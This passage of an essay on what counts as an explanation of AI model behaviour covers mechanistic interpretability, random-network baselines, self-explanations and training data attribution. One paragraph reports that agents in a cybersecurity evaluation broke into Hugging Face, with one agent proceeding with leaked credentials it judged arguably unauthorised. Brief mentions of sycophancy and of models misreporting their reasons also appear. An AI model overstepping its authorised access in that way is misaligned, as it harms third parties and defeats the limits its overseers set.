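Requiring a mechanism may also lead to a regress. Nerve cells signal through steps such as diffusion and binding, but each of these steps has its own mechanism, whose steps have mechanisms too. If an explanation can't leave out any of these mechanisms, it seems that nobody outside fundamental physics has explained anything.

Mechanists answer that explanations end at parts that researchers in a given field consider unproblematic. Rabiza (2024) applies this answer to explainable AI (XAI) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* and holds that practical considerations and the interests of the people asking determine the lowest level of an explanation. Kästner and Crook similarly deny that researchers must explain a model "all the way down" to its individual parameters. A person who wants to know why CLIP misclassified an apple can stop at the neurons that respond to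 both images and text.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can trace every arithmetic operation it performs, but a complete record of those operations explains little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who holds that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

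Stopping where the question requires is sensible, but it weakens the mechanists' case, because what counts as a gap then depends on what the person asking takes for granted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a heated metal rod as an example of a causal-mechanistic explanation. Its atoms vibrate more vigorously, this increases their average spacing, and so the rod gets longer. A physicist could ask why the spacing increases, since atoms that swung equally far in and out would keep the same average distance. (They swing further out than in, because neighbouring atoms resist compression more strongly than separation.)

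Not every explanation must give the mechanism. If the question determines how much detail about the mechanism an explanation needs, it can also determine whether the explanation needs any. An engineer choosing between two filters for web text needs to know how each would change the model's answers, and can treat training and the finished network as a single step. But if the engineer asks how the model arrives at an answer, facts about the filters are not enough, and the explanation must describe the mechanism.

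### What makes interpretability mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, not the larger system that samples tokens from the network's probabilities, runs web searches or adds standing instructions.

An ontic explanation refers to real things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's counterexample is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation goes step by step, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. They use "ontic" a little differently from Salmon. He contrasted causes in the world with arguments that lead us to expect an event, while they contrast real entities with idealisations that may be useful but needn't correspond to anything.

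A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain from cause to effect, "without any unexplained gaps". Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms mentions real things but leaves out the steps by which they make the cube heavy. The requirement also excludes explanations that rely only on a correlation, a purpose or a general law, such as saying that a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated.

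The last requirement is that an explanation be falsifiable. It should yield testable predictions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*.

A claim that cites only training data doesn't meet this definition. It isn't model-level, because web pages aren't part of the network, and it omits the steps from the pages to the reply. It can still be about real things and be falsifiable. For example, someone who blames false posts for the seahorse error can predict that a model trained without those posts won't make it.

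Claims about architecture can come closer to giving the mechanism. The lack of a seahorse token is a real feature of a model, but on its own it explains the error only in the way that being made of tungsten explains why the cube is heavy. It can form part of a mechanistic explanation if someone adds the steps by which the network gets from the question to a different symbol, as Huang tries to do.

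Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition marks the boundary of a field, and they don't mean to belittle whatever falls outside it. They compare leaving something out to declining to call daffodils tulips. A critic therefore can't use the definition to show that a well-tested claim about training data explains nothing.

Their idea of faithfulness is more useful for judging explanations within the field. An explanation of a network is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. This shows only how the network could work, because different methods can give the same outputs. One child may add two numbers by carrying digits and another by looking them up in a table, and both may always get the right answer. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate stages also match the network's activations at each layer, which is evidence that the network works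 the way the explanation describes.

*Evaluating Explanations* describes two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and gave what looked like valid explanations of the same model. Later work showed that the two proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. At least one of the explanations must therefore be wrong about how the model works, however well it accounts for the model's answers.

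Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behaviour has a single ideal explanation for researchers to discover. In their view, if a proposed explanation predicts the activations well at every layer and also passes tests in which researchers alter those activations, it would be close to a miracle for it to be badly wrong.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, finds a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on the researcher's settings. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where scientists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one level is real. Others often take the variation as a sign that the tool has not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues are probably right that several divisions can be correct at once,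 but two mechanisms that contradict each other still can't both be correct.

### Finding mechanisms through behaviour

Williams and colleagues call the division researchers often draw between mechanistic work and the study of behaviour "at best, misleading". Someone has to describe a behaviour before anyone can look for its mechanism, and the details of the behaviour help narrow down the possible mechanisms. Suppose a model adds numbers correctly unless the sum requires carrying a digit several times in a row. This pattern suggests that the model works digit by digit and hasn't simply memorised the answers. For this reason, Williams and colleagues recommend carefully designed studies of unusual cases and of the ways models fail.

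Research on an image classifier called InceptionV1 combined the two approaches. As Kästner and Crook recount, Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit for detecting curves that involves about 50,000 parameters across five layers. Its early neurons respond to simple edges and feed others that respond to lines, which feed the curve detectors. To check whether the curve detectors were only responding to a few familiar curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the detectors still responded. One researcher then set an artificial network's weights by hand to follow the same plan, and it responded to curves in a very similar way.

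Kästner and Crook want researchers to study whole AI systems like this, much as biologists study organisms. They are interested in the structure a network learns, not the architecture its programmers specify before training. The architecture limits what structure can form but doesn't determine it, since a network with the same architecture and random weights would not contain the curve circuit. By their standard, naming the architecture doesn't describe the mechanism, and even a description of the circuit doesn't explain why training produced it.

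Rabiza discusses the same research but makes a more modest claim for it. Craver's standard of completeness would require describing the physical chips that run the network. Researchers usually leave those out, so Rabiza calls their accounts of how networks work "mechanism sketches". Leaving out the chips is a much smaller omission than the one in "it picked it up from the web". Chip details rarely help explain why a model gave a certain answer, though they may matter if the problem is speed, as when someone runs a large model on a phone.

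Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further than Williams and colleagues by arguing that for some questions researchers have to study behaviour first. To find out whether a language model has beliefs, researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. But people can also accept a statement without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Beliefs and acceptances both guide what a person says, so a probe could succeed whether the model believes the statements or only accepts them.

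Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the practical stakes. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the stakes change, while an acceptance may change with the stakes. Testing a model for this difference means observing what it does in many situations, and Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to replace such observation. Their argument is strong for states such as belief, which people define partly by how a believer behaves in different circumstances. It is weaker for a case like the apple with a label, where people could see what CLIP did but were unsure what happened inside it.

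## How a true causal claim can fail to explain

A well-tested claim that false posts cause an error leaves out the mechanism but still gives an engineer something to change. Other causal claims are true but almost useless. The classic example comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which examiners ask a student doctor why opium puts people to sleep. The student answers that opium has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud.

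### Opium and the life force

The student's answer is usually called a pseudo-explanation because it only repeats the question in grander words. Lewis thought it contained a little information. Suppose opium merchants know that their product does nothing, and whenever a patient takes some, they sneak in and administer a real sleeping drug. The student's answer rules this out, because it implies that something in the opium itself puts patients to sleep. It also rules out the more realistic possibility that patients fall asleep because they expect to.

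Both verdicts are right because they concern different questions. Lewis imagined a patient who takes opium and falls asleep, and "opium has a dormitive virtue" is a poor but genuine answer to why that patient fell asleep. Molière's examiners asked why opium puts people to sleep at all, which the student's answer doesn't explain. Similarly, "it's sycophantic" helps a little to explain why a model agreed with one user's mistake, because it suggests that nobody had instructed the model to agree with customers. It doesn't explain why the model is sycophantic.

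Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, made a different complaint about entelechy, a life force that some biologists had proposed to explain what living things do. Its believers had no laws about it and no way to test claims about it, even indirectly, so nobody could use the idea to predict what an organism would do next. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted gravitational fields, which are also invisible, because physicists can test claims about them indirectly and have laws for how strong a field is and how objects move in it. Someone who attributes a chatbot's odd replies to its "persona" likewise needs a way to detect the persona and some account of how it will affect other conversations.

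Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone could have used it beforehand to predict the event. This standard is so demanding that, by their own account, a burst tyre at high speed doesn't fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. The standard also conflicts with Lewis's view that a good explanation of an unlikely event may show how unlikely it was. Requiring only that a claim make some outcomes more likely than others is enough to rule out entelechy as an explanation.

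### Four tests

One way to test a causal claim is to ask whether it rules anything out. "The reply emerged from a complex interaction between the model's data, its architecture and the prompt" is true of every reply from every language model, so it rules out no reply and almost no account of how a reply came about. "The reply came from a page that the search tool found" is shorter, but it rules out the possibility that the model relied only on what it learned in training.

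Another test of an explanation is whether people would have offered it if the opposite had happened. *Fake Explanations* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that if you are "equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge". In its example, a physics teacher shows students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side next to the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students suggest air currents or strange metals, and one might suggest heat conduction, but the teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. Heat conduction would normally make the near side warmer, so a student who also uses it to explain a cooler near side could use it to explain either result.

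Some readers of the post defended the student, saying that heat conduction is part of the true answer and, unlike magic, has equations behind it. Another commenter replied that anyone who applied the equations would see that they don't predict a warmer far side. Both points are correct, so heat conduction is a true causal claim that fails to explain why the far side was warmer. That side had warmed up while it faced the radiator, and the students needed to know that someone had then turned the plate.

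Some invented numbers show what a claim loses by fitting every outcome. Suppose one engineer thinks that post-training rewarded a model for agreeing, and therefore expects it to affirm 90% of the nonexistent emojis that users ask about. A colleague blames "something in the training" and would accept either answer, which amounts to giving each a probability of 50%. Every time the model affirms an emoji, the odds favouring the engineer's claim over the colleague's grow by a factor of

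0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8

After ten independent affirmations, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. A single denial would have cut them to a fifth of their previous value. No set of answers could favour the colleague's claim over a coin toss.

A claim about rewards can be true and still fail to explain what a model does. Developers commonly reward models both for being helpful and for avoiding harm. If a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, someone can say that it learned to avoid harm, and if it answers, that it learned to be helpful. To explain the model's behavior, they would have to say beforehand which requests it will refuse.

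Explanations that cite motives are especially prone to this problem. Hempel and Oppenheim use an example from Edgar Zilsel, in which a town has been bombed for a long time. It is as easy to understand why its people lost heart as why they became defiant. A forum essay, *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, finds the same pattern in explanations of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted in its written reasoning that using leaked credentials was arguably unauthorised, and then went ahead. An observer could say that success mattered more to the agent than the boundary did, but if the agent had stopped, the observer could have said that it understood the boundary and chose to respect it. The essay accepts such language as a description of behaviour, but argues that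 more evidence is needed before anyone treats it as an account of what happened inside the model.

This test needs care when chance is involved. "The program happened to draw that token" would explain a different token equally well, but it may still be correct and complete.

A causal claim can also fail to explain a behaviour by only redescribing it. Someone might say that a model gets long sums wrong because it lacks a robust grasp of arithmetic. If the only evidence for the poor grasp is the wrong sums, the claim means little more than that the model gets long sums wrong. It would become informative if the speaker could identify the poor grasp in some other way, for example by examining the network's activations.

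Finally, the cited factor may be present in all the outcomes someone wants to compare. "It invented a court case because it generates text from probabilities" doesn't explain why the model invented a case instead of citing a real one, since it generates text from probabilities in both situations. Lipton makes this point about contrastive questions.

A claim can pass some of these tests and fail others. The doctor's answer passes Yudkowsky's test, because nobody would have mentioned a dormitive virtue if the patient had stayed awake, but it is still a redescription. The student's answer about heat conduction fails Yudkowsky's test even though it isn't a redescription.

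### "It only predicts the next token"

People often use this phrase to explain why a language model made a mistake, or why it can't really reason or understand. It is partly true, because models learn by predicting the next token and produce replies one token at a time. It can be used to correct the belief that the network outputs whole paragraphs at once or looks up its replies in a list.

The fact that a network predicts the next token doesn't establish how it arrives at the probabilities. A network might give a high probability to "408" after "17 × 24 =" because it has memorised the answer or because it carries out some form of multiplication, and in both cases it is predicting the next token.

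Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for arguing that a system can't have or model a cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. To be valid, the argument needs evidence that a system fitting the description can't have or model the capacity. They add that a model's architecture, objective, size and training data often can't settle such disputes, which depend partly on what the model has learned.

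Calling a model a next-token predictor also doesn't explain its particular successes and failures. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can list pitchers from the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that can't explain why their abilities differ. A defender of the description could reply that one model predicts tokens in text about baseball and the other in text about baking. That is a better explanation, but only because it mentions the training data.

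Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a thing's function can change when its makers start improving it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy this way. They think WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never redesigned it for that. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers optimise them after pretraining to answer questions and give advice. This is a good reason not to treat pretraining as a chatbot's whole history. It is weaker evidence about how the chatbot works, since its function can change without much change in what happens inside it.

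The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues cite as an opponent, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models. But he also finds it noteworthy that predicting the next token is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen. So someone can insist that these models predict the next token without drawing the belittling conclusion.

A sound deflationary argument needs an extra premise about what such systems can't do, which "it only predicts the next token" leaves out. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, agrees that the bare redescription is "too cheap". The redescription also undermines itself, because anyone who says that a computer only does linear algebra could equally say that it only operates logic gates. Klein's own argument starts from the premise that human language use requires representations with more structure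 than an ordered list, such as a graph. Klein then argues from fixed mathematical properties of simple transformers that they support lists at best, and concludes that they model the text they learned from and not the human abilities that produced it. Opponents can dispute either premise, for instance by arguing that a network could build graphs out of simpler structures, as programmers routinely do. Klein wasn't entirely happy with the draft.

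### Why empty explanations satisfy

If such explanations tell people so little, it is odd that they accept them. The best-known evidence comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached people at a university copying machine and asked to go first, sometimes with no reason, sometimes "because I have to make copies", and sometimes because of being in a rush. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large otherwise. Silicon Canals gives the results for the 120 adults:

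| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| Being in a rush | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when little was at stake, but had no effect when the stakes were higher. The groups were small, however. The jump from 60% to 93% is a change from 9 people to 14 in groups of 15, and a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

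A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the experiment and found that recent papers in applied fields mentioned it without scepticism. The post also identified a partial replication from the mid-1980s, Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, which had four studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first study, which had 82 participants, people complied less often when the reason was within the experimenter's control, such as not wanting to wait. They were therefore paying some attention to what the reason meant, so the famous result is weak support for the idea that people will comply with a request if it includes any reason at all after the word "because".

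There is better evidence that people overestimate how well they understand causes. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of this "illusion of explanatory depth". In the first, sixteen graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. They lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. People were more overconfident about explanations than about facts, procedures or the plots of films. A thesis, *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, calls the illusion pervasive and confirms that having to produce an explanation can break it. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio again found that people reported less understanding after trying to explain how political policies work, but did not replicate an earlier finding that this also made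 their opinions more moderate. Someone who is satisfied with "it picked it up from its training data" could test their understanding by writing down the steps.

Technical detail can also make a bad explanation more appealing. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that merely restated the findings, with or without an irrelevant statement about the brain. Adding the neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to 81 people without training in the field and to 22 students taking a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reproduced the main effect in 2015. In 2016, Emily Hopkins and colleagues found that people preferred explanations in several sciences when they included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science. None of these experiments concerned neural networks,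 but talk of features and circuits could easily have the same appeal.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a software prototype that recommended meals. One group saw no explanation, another saw one without any real information, and a third saw a real one. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but with only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

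### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once. If someone tests 1,000 spots where nothing is happening and accepts any result with at most a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 50 will appear to respond.

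*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It defines a dead salmon as a case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. The system is usually a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Analyses of such networks have produced plausible maps of which parts of an image mattered, features that seemed meaningful, and even circuits.

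The paper includes experiments with BERT, an older language model. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to tell from the network's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. On 1,000 sentences, the probes did much better than guessing at every layer, which looks like good evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The researchers then repeated the process with 100 randomly reset copies of the network. They calculated

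p = (1 + number of random networks that did at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

so that if none of the 100 had matched BERT, p would have been about 0.01. In fact, no layer of the trained model was reliably better than the random ones, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

The probes did find information about sentiment, because a review's words carry it and much of it survives a pass through random layers. In another experiment, a probe used the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, to estimate the locations of places. Before the later layers had run, the representations of the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The probe did better on the final layers of the trained model than on versions in which those layers were random, so training had added something there, but the probe's raw score couldn't show how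 much.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They extracted features from the trained and random versions. Another language model then described what each feature responded to and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In the larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. When they gave a trained model noise instead of words, the predictions were little better than chance.

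However, features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So the study doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are useless. But if "this feature responds to the word 'river'" is true of both networks, it can't explain what the trained one learned. Comparing a network with a random copy is an experimental version of the tests above, because it shows whether the method would have produced the same explanation if the network had learned nothing.

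Comparing a network with a random copy is only a minimal check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. In its simplest example, two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour, and may report that A is the circuit. Another who switches off A could report that B is. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out B as the whole circuit, because the output changes to 1. In a large network, researchers may not know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

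In the essay about the Hugging Face incident, the author trained a network of 599,296 weights to add three-digit numbers and found that probes could read the answer from its activations almost perfectly. The author then moved activations between sums to find components that affected the answer, settled on hypotheses about them, and, as a precaution, tested these hypotheses on new sums. Some of them failed, even though they had looked convincing on the original examples.

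### Asking the model

A user can also ask the model why it gave an answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply isn't an explanation. To produce it, the model runs again and predicts more text. Sarkar thinks the model has no access to the weights, activations or training data behind the first output, so its account can't reflect them. He calls such accounts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

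The argument avoids the redescription fallacy because it rests on the claim about access, not on the description of the reply as more predicted text. But the claim about access is too strong for a transformer. When the model continues a conversation, its attention heads can use results it computed while processing the earlier text, including its own answer, so some information about how it reached the answer could be available. Experiments are needed to test whether the model uses this information to give an accurate account, and Sarkar cites several that found models misreporting the reasons for their outputs.

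In 2023, New York lawyers submitted a legal brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it said yes and that they could find the case in legal databases. ChatGPT would probably have said the same about a real case, so its answer was no evidence that this one existed.

Sarkar thinks these accounts can still be useful. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does. A clear description from the model can help them check it, even if they know nothing about how the model produced it.

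## Explaining a model by how it was trained

Developers can save copies of a model during training, compare them, and train it again with one thing changed, even if the model can't describe its own reasons accurately. Some researchers think this is the only way to explain certain facts about a finished model.

### Just-so stories

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the AI researcher Naomi Saphra warns that researchers who study only finished networks are likely to tell "just-so stories", which are pleasing accounts of what a trait is for. Her example is the bird that raises a cuckoo's chick. For centuries, Europeans thought this bird was honoured to have a guest. It does feed the chick eagerly, even after the chick has evicted the bird's own young. People saw the bird as a dupe only after Darwin had asked how such behaviour evolved.

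Finding attention heads that link verbs to their objects does not show that a model uses them to handle grammar. The heads could be a side effect of training, or they could have lost an earlier function, as the human tailbone did. Disabling them may not settle the question, because a network can behave erratically when it is put into a state that never occurred in training. It can also be a mistake to dismiss a structure because the finished model doesn't need it. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a later essay by Saphra, points out that the model may have needed that structure in order to learn.

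Saphra proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on copies saved at several earlier points in training. Saphra concedes that watching a model develop can't replace experiments for testing causal claims, and that simple facts, such as which words activate a neuron, can be established without studying the model's history.

Biderman, Saphra and colleagues complain that most mechanistic interpretability "remains fundamentally descriptive", because it shows what a network computes but not why it came to compute that. This is too harsh as a general verdict, since a tested account of a circuit does explain the replies the circuit produces, even if, in Mayr's terms, it gives only their proximate cause.

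Their argument from variation is stronger. One study they cite followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. It found that the general mechanism stayed much the same while the neurons that carried it out kept changing. A researcher who looked at only one finished model might have concluded that a particular neuron was essential, when another could have played the same role.

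### Neurons left over from early training

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mostly to one class of picture, such as dogs. Earlier researchers had found that disabling these neurons often did little harm, even though they look like an ideal starting point for explaining a network. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks acquire them at all.

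They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They scored each neuron with the formula

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is its average activation for its favourite class and *b* is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

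Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. Disabling the most selective neurons in these layers mostly did more damage early in training than later.

To find out whether the early peak mattered, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, with five runs for each of the main conditions. Networks penalised from the start ended up clearly less accurate. When the penalty started after one epoch or later, networks did almost as well as those with no penalty.

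Biderman and colleagues use this result to explain why selective neurons had disappointed researchers. They say the neurons are a remnant of early training. This is a good explanation of why these neurons exist, but it has limits. In the last group of layers, selective neurons stayed important throughout training. In the other layers, disabling random neurons did more damage than disabling selective ones, even at the start of training. Networks also slowly recovered if the penalty ended after the first few epochs, so the early peak is helpful but not indispensable. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the peak gives the later layers a crude shortcut while the network is still very simple, but they do not explain how this helps training succeed.

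### Bringing grammar forward

A second case is BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Earlier researchers had noticed that some of its attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three random starting points and measured how closely its attention followed the grammar of sentences during training. About 20,000 steps in, the match improved abruptly. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at identifying which of two sentences is grammatical.

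The order of events suggests that the heads made the ability possible, but some other change might have produced both. So Chen and colleagues altered the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises this kind of attention, and a negative λ rewards it. With the reward, the heads and the grammatical ability both appeared earlier. With the penalty on throughout, neither jump happened. The average scores after 100,000 steps were as follows.

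| Attention between grammatically linked words | Loss (lower is better) | General language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports that across 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds, how well attention followed grammar did not correlate significantly with how well the model did on the grammar test. Someone who compared only these finished models might have wrongly dismissed the attention heads as irrelevant.

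Chen and colleagues describe the heads as necessary for grammatical abilities. This is a little too strong, since the models that never developed them still scored 0.67, well above guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty also discourages a word from attending to its grammatical neighbours for any purpose, so it may have lowered the scores in some way other than by suppressing the heads. This objection is weaker for the runs with the reward, in which the heads and the ability both appeared early.

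The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that briefly holding the heads back made the model slightly better, although the advantage disappeared with longer training. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads compete with another useful strategy, which the network learns sooner when the heads are absent. Someone examining only an ordinary finished BERT would have had no reason to suspect this competition.

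Biderman and colleagues want research on training to go further and predict results. Their best example is memorisation. Researchers working on the Pythia models predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction.

In other areas, knowing the cause is not enough to make predictions. Suppose developers want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as women really work in it. The proportion of women in the training images clearly matters, but the developers don't know how a given proportion will affect the output. Matching the training images to the real proportion doesn't make the generated images match it, and no one yet has a training method that does.

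### Studying Shakespeare to explain GPT-4

Cleo Nardo made a bolder case for the data in March 2023. Nardo imagined giving GPT-4 a scene from *Julius Caesar* in which Caesar decides to stay at home on the day of his assassination. To predict what the model would write next, Nardo recommended studying Shakespeare's plays, the English of the period and the politics of the late Roman Republic, not transformers. In the same way, someone who wants to explain a chess program's moves should learn chess strategy rather than the program's search algorithm.

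The reasoning is that, as a model's loss falls, the probabilities it gives to possible continuations get closer to those in its training text. That text depends on the world it describes, so we can learn about the model by studying the world. Nardo limited the claim to particular prompts, and accepted that studying the architecture better explains what a model does across all prompts.

Training data often does explain a model's output. If a model gives Paris as the capital of France and someone asks why it didn't give Lyon, a sensible reply is that the capital is Paris and most writers get this right. One commenter found this unsatisfying because it doesn't help answer other questions, such as which capitals the model gets wrong or whether it has learned that a country can change its capital. The commenter mentioned Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading people's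 reactions, so "because the sum is seven" would have been a poor explanation of why he tapped seven times.

Other commenters pointed out that the relevant data isn't always about the subject of the prompt. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, and the examples and ratings used in that training might explain more than the web text does. Another said that earlier GPT models sometimes repeated paragraphs because the software that converted web pages to plain text had done so. Someone might guess that after reading a sample of the training text, but wouldn't from being an expert on Rome.

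One reply questioned whether low loss guarantees much about a model's behaviour. Imagine a model that estimates how likely it is that a text comes from its training data. Whenever the chance is below 1 in 100,000, it puts 99% of its probability on a junk token and divides the remaining 1% as it normally would. If its estimates are reliable, this raises its average loss by less than

0.00001 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.000046

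Developers would hardly notice such a small increase, but the model would produce nonsense whenever its input was different enough from its training text. Knowledge of Rome would not help explain that.

### The influence of one example

Nardo's approach treats the training data as a whole, while training data attribution looks at individual examples. The classic attribution method, the influence function, estimates how a behaviour would change if one example were given slightly more weight in training.

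Let θ be a model's weights, and let L(z, θ) be its loss on an example z. Training adjusts θ to reduce J(θ), the average loss over n examples. Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability that the model says there is a seahorse emoji. The symbol ∇ means the gradient of whatever follows it.

Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the minimum, no small change in the weights lowers this total, so its gradient is zero:

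∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

If ε rises slightly from zero, the weights have to shift to keep the equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is a table of how each entry in the gradient of J changes as each weight changes. Solving for the shift in the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). To find the effect on the behaviour, we multiply each weight's shift by its effect on f and add up the results, which is what the raised T below means:

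influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

A positive influence means that giving z more weight would increase f. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that removing it would change f by −1/n times the influence. The formula includes H⁻¹ because the other examples constrain some combinations of weights much more than others. An example can move the model furthest in directions where the average loss is nearly flat.

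The formula can be tested on a toy model that consists of a single number, θ. The training examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the loss on each example z is ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to their average, 5. H is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the example 8 is 5 − 8 = −3. If f is just θ, the influence of that example is 3, and the formula predicts that removing it would lower θ by 3 ÷ 4, to 4.25. The actual average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. The error is large because the removed example is a quarter of the data. With a million examples, it would be tiny.

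The derivation assumes that J, L and f are smooth, that training has reached a minimum, that J curves upwards in every direction there (otherwise H has no inverse), and that the change is small enough for a straight-line estimate. Most of these assumptions fail for large language models. Developers stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the loss is almost flat in many directions. For a model with a billion weights, H would also have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also leaves out the order of the training examples.

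### What "without this document" means

There are two ways to train a model without a given document. A researcher can train from scratch many times, each time with new random weights and the data in a new order, and average the results. Or they can repeat the original run with only that document removed. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two.

The answers can differ because data that comes late in training tends to have more influence. Suppose a false post about the seahorse emoji arrived in the last hour of a run. It may have a large effect on the finished model. In most reshuffled runs the post would arrive earlier and have less effect, so the average effect of removing it could be close to zero. A court deciding whether a document contributed to the harm done by one product should ask about the actual run, while a developer choosing data for the next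 model needs the average.

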